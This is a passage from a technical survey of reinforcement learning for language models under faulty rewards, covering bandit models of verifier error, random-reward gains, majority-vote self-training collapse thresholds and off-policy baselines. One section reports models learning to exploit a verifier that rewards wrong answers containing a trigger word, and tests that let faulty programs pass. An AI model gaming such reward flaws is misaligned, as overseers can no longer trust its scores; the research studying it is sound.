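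The equation's worst error is in the size of the collapse at $J=-0.1$. It predicts that if every problem started at 12.8% accuracy, falling to 0.16% would take roughly 2,000 times as long as the clean run's rise to 20.8%, but both took 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, adding false negatives and lowering $J$ further. Shared parameters could also be responsible, because one learned error can break the programs for every problem at once, whereas in the bandit each problem has to deteriorate separately.

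Sharing can also protect a model from noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for every answer to 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. The average $J$ was 0.2, but each flipped question had a $J$ of −1, so a separate bandit for each question would have unlearned the flipped 40%. What the model learned from the other questions must have outweighed the effect of the flipped ones. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, although the average $J$ was 0.4.

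### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The experiment flipped verdicts at random, so the model could not make a false positive more likely. Real verifier errors often have a pattern. Suppose a verifier accepts all right answers and also any wrong answer containing a certain word, and that 1% of wrong answers contain it. $J$ is 0.99, but a wrong answer with that word gets the same reward as a right one. If training makes the word more common in wrong answers, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls.

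*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such patterns on a relatively simple task. Depending on the pattern, learning was slow, stalled early or collapsed, and $J$ predicted poorly which would happen. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the verifier rewarded wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Another trigger was rewarded only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

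Ordinary gaps in software tests seem to be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on tests that let some faulty programs through but still had a $J$ well above zero. As the bandit predicts, faulty programs did not take over in any family. Their share fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training was extended to twice the length. In theory the share should eventually fall to zero, but a slow enough decline would look flat over a run of that length.

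### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

About seven months before the bandit model appeared, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a result that seems to contradict the bandit model, in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss, so $J=0$. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained on correct rewards.

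The effect depended heavily on the model. The table shows two measurements of each model before training: how often it wrote Python in its answers, and how its score changed when the researchers made it begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Starting score | Answers with Python | Change when starting with Python | After training on random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 49.4% | 65.0% | +15.0 | +21.4 |
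| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | 36.2% | 53.6% | +24.2 | improved, but only after 100 steps |
| **OLMo2-7B** | 9.0% | none | −1.2 | roughly flat |
| **OLMo2-7B-SFT** | 21.4% | 98.0% | −2.8 | roughly flat |
| **Llama3.1-8B-Instruct** | 36.8% | none | −21.6 | little gain, or a loss |
| **Llama3.2-3B-Instruct** | 36.8% | none | −28.6 | little gain, or a loss |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not run the Python it wrote, but it solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points to accuracy, or half the gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from using a method the model already had. The Python opening alone added 15 points.

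Rad and colleagues' run at $J=0$ used the same coin-toss reward on another Qwen model, and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Their task already required writing Python, so the model had no better style of answer to switch to.

The result of rewarding wrong answers is even harder to reconcile with the bandit model. Shao and colleagues selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. Right answers earned nothing, so $J$ was negative, yet the MATH-500 score rose by 24.1 points. The equation predicts that the model will learn the wrong answers to the training problems, but it does not describe what carries over to other problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels were close to the correct answers, and that earning the reward still required an answer in a readable format.

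### Clipping, memorised problems or a readier model

Gupta and Joshi still list the cause of these gains as an open disagreement. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping.

GRPO stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, commonly a fifth, since the last batch of answers. This limit, called clipping, can stop rewards from raising a 10% token further while penalties still lower it, but it never affects a 90% token, whose probability can't rise by a fifth. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already does most often, even when rewards carry no information. Rad and colleagues leave clipping out of their equation because its effect is second-order in the step size. But the first-order term is zero at $J=0$, so a second-order effect could decide the outcome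 there.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the steady rise in code and accuracy disappeared over 650 steps. Without clipping, results went up or down depending on the seed.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly the opposite. Its runs on the same model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. These runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the paper's calculation that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The calculation doesn't rule clipping out, because random rewards push in both directions and largely cancel over time, so a steady push one seventeenth as large would overtake them after about 300 steps.

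Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME problems fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. The 2025 problems were written after the models' training data ended, and on these, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

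The scores reported for models before training are also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared these scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those from official releases or standardised tests, and found discrepancies. If researchers test the untrained model with a poor prompt, training can seem to improve the model's mathematics when it has only corrected the answer format. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B considerably before any training.

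Chen and colleagues think strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. In a run without clipping, a version of Llama trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps under random rewards. Its gradients then exploded around step 150. However, they note that its parent models showed signs of contamination on MATH-500 too.

Their theory measures the harm as the advantage that right answers lose when scoring is random. With $n$ right answers in a group of $G$, the expected loss is $n(G-n)/G$. For a group of 16, the loss is 1.75 with either 14 right answers or 2. This loss cancels the advantage that right answers would get under correct rewards, so their expected advantage under random scoring is zero at any level of accuracy. The formula may help explain why strong models are more stable, but it does not explain why they improve.

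The most recent experiments make memorised answers and model strength less convincing as complete explanations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers. It compared two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of main pretraining and one from slightly later, after the model had started training on a selection of higher-quality data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates.

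| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| **Earlier version** | later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| **Later version** | earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| **Later version** | later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. Both learners had the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between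 14.5% and 23%.

The best runs make the effect look more reliable than it is. When the later version learned from the earlier one's answers, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points on average. Identifying that run also requires a test with correct answers, so the selection uses information about correctness even though the rewards contain none.

Part of the average gain could be a side effect of measuring accuracy in percentage points. Suppose random rewards are equally likely to move the logit of a right answer up or down by 2. A model that starts at 13.5% then ends at either 53.6% or 2.1%, which averages 27.8%, even though the average change in the logit is zero. Averaging the runs' changes in logits instead of percentage points would remove this effect. The effect can't account for the gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because that model started near 50%,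 where equal moves up and down in the logit roughly cancel in percentage points too.

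## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself: a predicted collapse threshold

In the bandit model of a faulty verifier, the error rates are fixed. They are no longer fixed when the reward comes from a language model's own answers, as in test-time reinforcement learning, which trains on problems that have no answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and the most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

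If five of the model's eight answers agree, training on the majority vote makes that answer more likely, so the next vote is more one-sided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the leading answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Viewed as a faulty verifier, the vote has $J=1$ on problems where the majority is right and a negative $J$ on problems where it is wrong.

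Training on the vote can still help a lot. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters its mistakes among many wrong answers will end up right every time. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) found that training on the vote raised scores by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models, across seven models and five benchmarks. But if the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, the right answer disappears, and a verifier or any other method that chooses among the model's samples afterwards can't recover it.

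### One problem with $n$ possible answers

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how much exploration prevents this. By exploration they mean anything added to the reward or the loss to stop the policy from concentrating on a few answers. Their model is a bandit with a softmax policy over $n$ answers to one problem. In its simplest form, an answer's reward is its own probability $p_i$, the chance that a second sample would agree with it. The average reward is then $S=\sum_j p_j^2$. Each logit moves by its probability times its advantage, and exploration adds a pull of strength $c$ towards the uniform policy:

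$$\dot y_i=p_i(p_i-S)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big)$$

Suppose all answers are almost equally likely and one of them has probability $\frac1n+\delta$. To first order, $S$ is still $\frac1n$, so the right-hand side becomes $(\frac1n-c)\,\delta$. The lead grows if $c$ is below $1/n$ and shrinks if $c$ is above it, so the uniform policy is stable only in the second case.

At a fixed point the right-hand side is zero for every answer, which gives

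$$p_i^2-(S+c)\,p_i+\frac cn=0$$

All the answers obey the same quadratic equation, so their probabilities take at most two values, and the product of those values is $c/n$. If one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, then $M\cdot\frac{1-M}{n-1}=\frac cn$, or

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M=\frac12$, where it equals $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$. If $c$ is above this value, no policy with a single leader is a fixed point, and Hwang and Hwang proved that learning always ends at the uniform policy. If $c$ is below $1/n$, they proved that from almost every start, the answer that was ahead at the beginning ends up dominant.

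Between the two thresholds, the equation has two solutions for $M$ above $1/n$. The larger is stable and the smaller is a tipping point. A leader that starts above the tipping point grows, and one that starts below it shrinks until all answers are equally likely. With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.1 and $10/36\approx0.278$:

| Exploration strength $c$ | Tipping point | Final share of a leader that starts above it |
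|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | none; any lead grows | 95% |
| **0.15** | 16% | 84% |
| **0.20** | 24% | 76% |
| **0.25** | 34% | 66% |
| **0.30** | none; every lead shrinks | – |

Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration than undoing it. When the leading answer has 15% of the probability, $c$ must exceed 0.142 to prevent collapse, but once that answer has half, $c$ must exceed 0.278 to reverse it. If $c$ rises slowly from zero in a collapsed policy, the leading answer's share declines smoothly to 50% and then falls abruptly to 10%. If $c$ then declines, the policy stays uniform until $c$ reaches 0.1, where one answer jumps to 90%.

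The thresholds depend on the exact reward. With a real majority vote among 16 samples and ten possible answers, they are 0.363 and 0.766 for policies with one leading answer. The usual form of test-time training includes a KL penalty of strength 0.001. That penalty pulls towards the original model rather than the uniform policy, so it is only loosely comparable to these thresholds, but it is hundreds of times too weak to prevent collapse.

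Raising the sampling temperature, another common remedy, changes only the speed of the collapse. In one simulation, the leading answer reached 99.9% after 950 steps at temperature 1, 300 steps at 1.2 and 100 steps at 2.

An exploration term that applies the same rule to every answer cannot correct a wrong majority. For one answer to overtake another, the two would first have to become equally likely. Their probabilities would then change at the same rate, so they would stay equal. Exploration can therefore keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but something else is needed to select it.

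### Before or after GRPO's division

When smoothing succeeds in this model, it makes every answer equally likely, which erases whatever the policy had learned. A bonus for rare answers can instead stop the most likely answer's probability from rising all the way to 1. If $N$ of the $G$ answers in a group agree, each of them receives a bonus of $-c_b\ln(N/G)$, where $c_b$ sets the bonus's strength.

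GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and the bonus can be added before or after that division. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) adds its bonus before the division. GRPO applies its KL penalty afterward.

Take a policy that has almost collapsed. Most of its groups are unanimous and so teach it nothing. The usual exception is a group with $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. Each copy of the leader gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus of $c_b\ln\frac{G}{G-1}$. The odd answer gets no reward but a bonus of $c_b\ln G$. If the bonus enters before the division, the odd answer comes out ahead when

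$$c_b\ln G>1+c_b\ln\frac{G}{G-1},\qquad\text{or}\qquad c_b>\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

The threshold is 0.514 for groups of eight. Dividing both totals by the standard deviation doesn't change which is larger, so the division doesn't affect the threshold.

If the bonus is added after the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, the threshold depends on that standard deviation. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, it is 0.33, so the division increases the gap in reward from 1 to 3.02. The gap in bonus is still $c_b\ln7$, or $1.95\,c_b$, so the threshold rises to 1.55.

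A policy that has not yet collapsed needs a slightly smaller bonus to stay spread out. In a group where six answers agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, the standard deviation is larger, and a bonus of 1.29 is enough to favour the two odd answers. Hwang and Hwang averaged over all possible groups and found a threshold of 1.375 when the number of possible answers is unlimited. Between 1.375 and 1.55, a spread-out policy stays spread out and a collapsed one stays collapsed.

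| Group size | Bonus before the division | After it, to prevent collapse | After it, to undo collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 0.514 | 1.375 | 1.554 |
| **16** | 0.369 | 0.938 | 1.526 |
| **32** | 0.291 | 0.705 | 1.674 |
| **64** | 0.241 | 0.565 | 1.946 |

When the bonus is added before the division and is just above its threshold, the policy settles on a leading answer whose probability stays below 1. At $c_b=0.6$ and a group size of eight, groups with six or seven matching answers lower that probability, and groups with two to five raise it. The two effects balance when the probability is about 71%.

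These thresholds come from exact sums, but only for policies with one leading option and equally likely alternatives. The thresholds for smoothing towards the uniform policy are full theorems.

### Three tests of increasing realism

Hwang and Hwang tested the predictions on a small network, a language model that answers with one letter, and a language model that writes out full solutions.

| Test | Exploration | Predicted threshold | Measured threshold |
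|---|---|---|---|
| **Small network** | smoothing, to prevent collapse | 0.143 | 0.16–0.20 |
| **Small network** | smoothing, to undo collapse | 0.283 | 0.28 |
| **One-letter answers** | smoothing, slowly lowered until collapse | 0.0875 | 0.103–0.119 |
| **One-letter answers** | smoothing, slowly raised until release | 0.243 | 0.240–0.243 |
| **One-letter answers** | bonus before the division, groups of 8 | 0.514 | 0.41–0.64 |
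| **One-letter answers** | bonus after the division, groups of 8 | 1.454 | 1.16–1.71 |
| **Full solutions** | bonus before the division, groups of 8 | 0.514 | 0.45–0.60 |
| **Full solutions** | bonus after the division, groups of 8 | 1.375 | 1.2–1.8 |

The small network chose among 256 ordered actions in each of 32 situations. The actions resemble the steps into which some robot-control models divide a movement's range. Each sampled action's reward was the fraction of the other 63 samples that matched it. The smoothing pulled the policy towards a blurred copy of itself, so a policy that didn't collapse formed a broad peak instead of becoming uniform. The simple formulas don't cover this case, so the thresholds come from a computer-assisted proof.

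As predicted, the outcome depended on the starting policy. For $c$ between 0.20 and 0.26, policies that started broad stayed broad, and most that started collapsed stayed collapsed. AdamW, a common optimiser, needed more smoothing than plain gradient descent to prevent collapse (0.20 against 0.16). Near the broad peak the gradient is mostly noise, but AdamW still takes full-size steps, which can push the policy out of its stable state.

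Experiments with the network also confirmed that the learning rate's effect on the threshold depends on how exploration enters the update. In theory, if the smoothing is part of the loss, the learning rate scales reward and exploration equally and should not move the threshold. With the smoothing in the loss, a narrower blur and plain gradient descent, the threshold stayed between 0.297 and 0.304 as the learning rate rose tenfold. When a separate update with its own fixed step size applied the smoothing, the threshold rose from 0.095 to 0.892.

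When only the reward was divided by its standard deviation, the outcome no longer depended on where training started. In this test, the standard deviation is small when the policy is broad and grows as the policy sharpens, so the division strengthens the reward for every policy, but most for broad ones. Both thresholds rise, but the threshold for preventing collapse rises more, so they meet at a smoothing strength between 2.5 and 3.

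### One-letter answers

For the next test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Each answer was a single letter, so Hwang and Hwang could read the exact probability of every option from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

They first used the agreement reward and changed the smoothing strength slowly over 900 steps. The predicted thresholds are slightly lower than 0.1 and 0.278 because the groups had only 16 samples. Three of the four collapsed policies recovered at the first measurement at the predicted strength, and the fourth recovered one measurement earlier. In the other direction, the policies collapsed at strengths 17 to 36% above the predicted threshold, probably because noise pushed them past a tipping point that was already close.

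Runs at a fixed strength matched the toy model less well. Collapsed policies often recovered at a strength of 0.18, well below 0.243, and the strength they needed changed with the learning rate, which has no effect in the toy model. This may be because the questions share parameters.

The tests of the bonus used a majority vote as the reward and groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64. For each group size and each placement of the bonus, two runs used 0.8 times the predicted threshold and two used about 1.25 times. All the runs below the predicted threshold collapsed, and none above it did. The predictions are therefore right to within about 25%, which is precise enough to confirm that larger groups need a smaller bonus. At a group size of 64, a bonus of 0.974 after the division kept a spread-out policy from collapsing but did not rescue a collapsed one, as the model predicts.

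### Full solutions to mathematics problems

The most realistic test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH-500 with eight solutions per group. A problem counted as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer. The percentages below exclude problems where nearly all samples already agreed before training and problems where too many samples lacked an answer.

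Without a bonus, 66 to 79% of problems collapsed. A bonus of 0.6 added before the division reduced this to between 0 and 2% in all six runs. The same bonus added after the division had almost no effect, with 62 to 77% of problems collapsing in five runs.

Three runs at each of several other strengths narrowed down the thresholds. With a bonus of 0.45 before the division, 55 to 76% of problems still collapsed, so the threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.6. After the division, 36 to 57% collapsed at 1.2, 10 to 16% at 1.45, and none at 1.8 in the two runs that still produced answers. The change is gradual because different problems collapse at different strengths, so the range of 1.2 to 1.8 does not bracket a single sharp threshold. The model stopped giving final answers in the third run at 1.8 and in one run at 0.8 before the division.

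The model was less accurate about where the policies would settle. At a bonus of 0.6 before the division, it predicted that the leading answer would hold 71 to 88% of the probability, depending on how many rival answers a problem has. The leading answer actually held 56 to 67%.

### What preventing collapse costs

The bonus that prevented collapse also removed most of the benefit of training. The table compares the model before training with the averages of six runs without a bonus and six with a bonus of 0.6 (before the division). Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is right. For the last column, a separate model that scores each step of a solution chose one of the 32 answers.

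| | Pass@1 | Majority of 32 | Pass@32 | Chosen by a scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.354 | 0.537 | 0.816 | 0.603 |
| **Trained without a bonus** | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.561 | 0.526 |
| **Trained with a bonus** | 0.365 | 0.518 | 0.710 | 0.569 |

Without the bonus, a single answer became almost as good as a majority vote, but the vote did not improve. Training had mostly taught the model to give its majority answer straight away. With the bonus, the 32 samples more often included the right answer, but a single sample was hardly better than before training.

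The untrained model did best on every measure except pass@1. For someone who can afford 32 samples and a scoring model, the bonus only limited the damage of training. (The difference between 0.603 and 0.569 could be chance.)

The choice of problems made this result more likely. Hwang and Hwang used the correct answers to select problems so that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them, and on those problems training on the vote reinforces the wrong answer. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks, where training on the vote usually helps. The thresholds should depend less on the selection, because the model's equations don't depend on which answer is right.

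The test also used only one model family and did not compare the bonus with other remedies. Its set-up differed from the original method, which votes over 64 answers, trains on 32 of them and updates all the model's weights at a much lower learning rate. For groups of 32, the formulas give thresholds of about 0.29 before the division and 0.7 after it, but Hwang and Hwang did not test these values in the original set-up.

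### Why different questions ended on the same letter

The 64 multiple-choice questions tended to collapse onto the same letter, although the model treats one prompt at a time and so predicts that each question will collapse onto whichever of its answers was most likely early on. In nine of ten runs that started spread out and collapsed at a fixed smoothing strength, every question ended with the same most likely letter, and in the tenth 92% of them did. In another set of runs, where all the questions had settled on one letter, accuracy was 0.12, close to guessing. Hwang and Hwang therefore count each run as one observation, not 64. The shared movement may have made the model's predictions more accurate, because 64 questions that move together behave much like a single policy.

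Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, has a small model of this coupling. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the logit of + on problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is a parameter that all the problems share, such as a general preference for one letter. The coupling strength is $\lambda$. With a majority vote among three samples, a problem on its own pushes its logit at the average rate

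$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of +. Hwang and Hwang's agreement reward gives the same expression when there are two answers, so the two models describe a single problem in the same way.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all with logits of size $a$. Their pushes on $v$ cancel, apart from sampling noise, which leaves a small common shift $w$ in every logit. Each problem gets only a $1/N$ share of the training, but the shared parameter collects the pushes from all of them. In units where the learning rate is 1,

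$$\dot a=\frac{F(a)}{N},\qquad \dot w=\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$$

Here $F'$ is the slope of $F$ with respect to the logit. The shift grows while the slope is positive, which is the case until each problem's favourite answer reaches a probability of about 79%. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating up to that point shows that the shift grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}\right)^{\lambda^2N}$$

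The number of problems is in the exponent because with more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, which gives the shared drift more time to grow. If $\lambda=0.1$ and each problem's favourite answer starts at 62%, the drift grows by a factor of about 1.7 with 100 problems and about 170 with 1,000. In simulations with this value of $\lambda$, half the runs with about 536 problems ended with most problems on the same answer. Well above that number of problems, accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

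Ding uses "collapse" only for this shared outcome. Below the threshold, the model's answer to each problem still converges to that problem's initial majority answer, so training on fewer problems does not save a correct answer that starts in the minority.

The toy model could explain a pattern in real language models. Ding cites a study by He and colleagues in which training without labels was stable on up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong on 512 or more. This matches the direction of the toy model's prediction, but nobody has measured the coupling in those language models, so the result doesn't test the predicted threshold value.

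The mathematics test showed no such convergence. At a bonus of 0.6 or less, no answer was the favourite on more than nine of the 128 problems. Free-form answers differ from problem to problem, so a shared preference for one answer probably has less effect than a preference for a letter.

### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the mechanism on a small transformer that read six digits and judged whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, it learned from its own majority votes. An ordinary version collapsed onto one answer more often when it trained on more problems or started out less certain. Ding built a second version so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its preference. This version could not favour one answer on every input, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned,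 and stronger biases caused it more often.

That is good evidence for the cause, but the numerical predictions were poor. A simulation set up from measurements of each network before training correctly predicted in 71% of cases whether most runs would collapse, no better than always predicting collapse. For one network the theory predicted no growth in the shared drift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. One reason for these errors is that the coupling changes as some networks learn.

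Ding's remedy is a bonus for variety among the answers to different problems. In the small model, a bonus strength above one half stops the shared drift. In the transformer, the bonus kept the two answers in balance, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network now divided the inputs by a pattern unrelated to the sums.

Exploration on each problem separately should also slow the shared drift, because smoothing lowers the slope of $F$. If collapse still required the same total growth, adding Hwang and Hwang's smoothing at $c=0.2$ to the example with $\lambda=0.1$ would raise the critical number of problems by about 70%. Neither paper includes a test of this combination, and Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

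## Learning from old samples: a bandit model of the baseline

The bandits in the last two sections learn from answers that the current policy has just produced. Language models often learn from older answers. Separate machines generate the answers with a copy of the model, and refreshing that copy after every update would leave some machines idle while others worked. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards can also be slow, since scoring generated code or a task on the web can take minutes or even hours. Generating answers also takes a lot of compute, which makes it tempting to use each one for several updates.

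The standard correction for old answers is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's update by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. This gives the right update on average, but the ratio for a long answer is a product of many token ratios and can be enormous. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Arnal and colleagues studied training without any correction, where the outcome depends on the baseline, even though the baseline hardly matters when the answers are fresh.

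### Why the baseline stops cancelling

They analysed REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, which changes the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward $r$ minus a baseline $V$. Suppose the samples come from an old policy $\mu$ while the learner's own policy is $\pi$. In a bandit with a softmax policy, each logit moves on average at the rate

$$\dot y(a)=w(a)-W\pi(a),\qquad w(a)=\mu(a)\,[r(a)-V],\qquad W=\sum_b w(b)$$

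The weight $w(a)$ is the push that the old samples give to action $a$. The weights sum to $W$, the old policy's average reward minus $V$.

If the samples are fresh, $\mu=\pi$ and $V$ cancels, leaving the ordinary softmax update, $\pi(a)[r(a)-\bar r]$. With old samples, $V$ stays in the equation, and the behaviour changes when $V$ passes the old policy's average reward, where $W$ changes sign.

### Three actions sampled equally often

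If three actions have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and an old policy chooses each a third of the time, its average reward is 0.5. With $V=0.25$, the weights are $\frac14$, $\frac1{12}$ and $-\frac1{12}$, so $W=\frac14$. The term $-W\pi(a)$ slows the growth of an action's logit more as the action becomes more probable. The first two actions settle where their logits rise equally fast, at probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The third action's logit keeps falling, so its probability goes to zero.

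With $V=0.6$, $W$ is −0.1 and the same term speeds up whichever action is already ahead. Nothing holds the leader back, and the policy concentrates on one action. Here are the final policies for a range of baselines:

| Baseline $V$ | Sum of weights $W$ | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 1.0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| **0** | 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 |
| **0.4** | 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
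| **0.6** | −0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **0.7** | −0.2 | the first or second action alone, depending on the start |

At $V=0.4$, the second action has already disappeared, although $W$ is still positive. Two actions can coexist only if $W$ is larger than the difference between their weights, which in this example requires $V$ to be below one third. So variety shrinks gradually as $V$ rises, whereas the policy's probabilities start to reinforce themselves only at the threshold. Far enough above the threshold, the policy can settle on a worse action. At $V=0.7$, a learner that starts with less than about 8% on the best action and the rest on the second ends up on the second.

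In a bandit, a policy loses nothing by concentrating on the best action. But it can concentrate on a worse one if the old policy rarely chose the best, because an action's weight depends on how often it was sampled as well as on its reward. Suppose the old policy chose the three actions 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.35. With $V=0.35$, the second action has the largest weight (0.075, against 0.065 for the best action). The new policy therefore stops choosing the best action, and collecting fresh samples from the new policy can't bring that action back.

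With $V=0.1$, the best action still has a probability of 28% after the first round. If the learner draws new samples from its updated policy each round, that probability rises to 47%, 66% and 82% over the next three rounds. Arnal and colleagues proved that such rounds never lower the expected reward if $V$ is below the old policy's average. Repeated rounds reach the best action only if $V$ is also below a second, lower threshold, which is one third in this example; a very low $V$ is safe but slows progress.

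### Pushing down old failures

When $V=0.25$, the third action's logit falls forever at a rate of at least $\frac1{12}$, even after the action's probability has become negligible, because the old data contain the same failures however unlikely they have become. This can't happen with fresh samples, where a failure appears less often as the learner produces it less often, so the downward push on its logit fades.

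*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains this through the objective. The learner can gain only so much by raising the probability of old successes, because the best it can do is match the old policy's proportions among them, but it can gain without limit by lowering the probability of old failures, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. This is harmless in the bandit, where each action has its own logit and the surviving actions keep their relative probabilities, but in a neural network the parameters that lower a failure's probability also affect other answers.

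### One hundred arms

Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on a bandit with 100 arms, each with an average reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The old policy was very uneven, choosing its most likely arm nearly 10% of the time and its least likely arm about once in 200,000 draws. The policy's average reward was about 0.54.

As $V$ rose towards 0.54, the learner's final reward improved, but it never exceeded about 0.89, although the best arm paid 0.999. When $V$ crossed 0.54, the set of surviving arms dropped to one. (By their formula, the last rival should disappear slightly earlier, as in the three-action example.)

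They then let the learner refresh its samples 40 times, with 500 updates between refreshes. When $V$ was below the average, every round improved the policy. When $V$ was at or above the average, the learner got stuck on a suboptimal arm in the first round and never recovered. Values just below the average, 0.525 and 0.54, also gave worse final results than values of 0.5 or less.

### The language-model runs

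In a language model, every prompt has its own average reward, so Arnal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and set the baseline to the answers' average reward plus an offset $\delta V$. The predicted threshold is $\delta V=0$ for every prompt. GRPO uses the group average with no offset, so its baseline lies exactly on this threshold.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school problems, and on about 142,000 competition problems from NuminaMath. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They copied the latest weights to the model that generated the answers only once every 250 updates, and the loss included no importance weights, clipping or KL penalty.

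The MATH experiments used offsets of −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Below zero, training accuracy tended to be higher when the offset was closer to zero. At zero and above, accuracy collapsed on both training and test problems, and it collapsed sooner with larger offsets. In repeated runs with Llama 8B, all seven at an offset of 0 collapsed, while the seven at −0.1 were more stable.

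The measured threshold is therefore between −0.1 and 0, on a scale where right and wrong answers differ by 2. That is close to the prediction, but the match may partly depend on the length of the runs. At an offset of zero, the collapse came only at the very end of training. Since lower offsets delay it, a longer run might have collapsed at −0.1 as well.

The bandit is worse at predicting what the collapse looks like. Training accuracy fell in the real runs, but the bandit implies that it should rise. With right-or-wrong rewards and an offset of zero, only right answers have positive weights, so the policy should end up choosing a right answer for each training prompt that has at least one. Arnal and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of the diversity that a language model needs to handle many different problems. The entropy of the policies, a measure of how varied their choices are,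 did fall faster at higher offsets.

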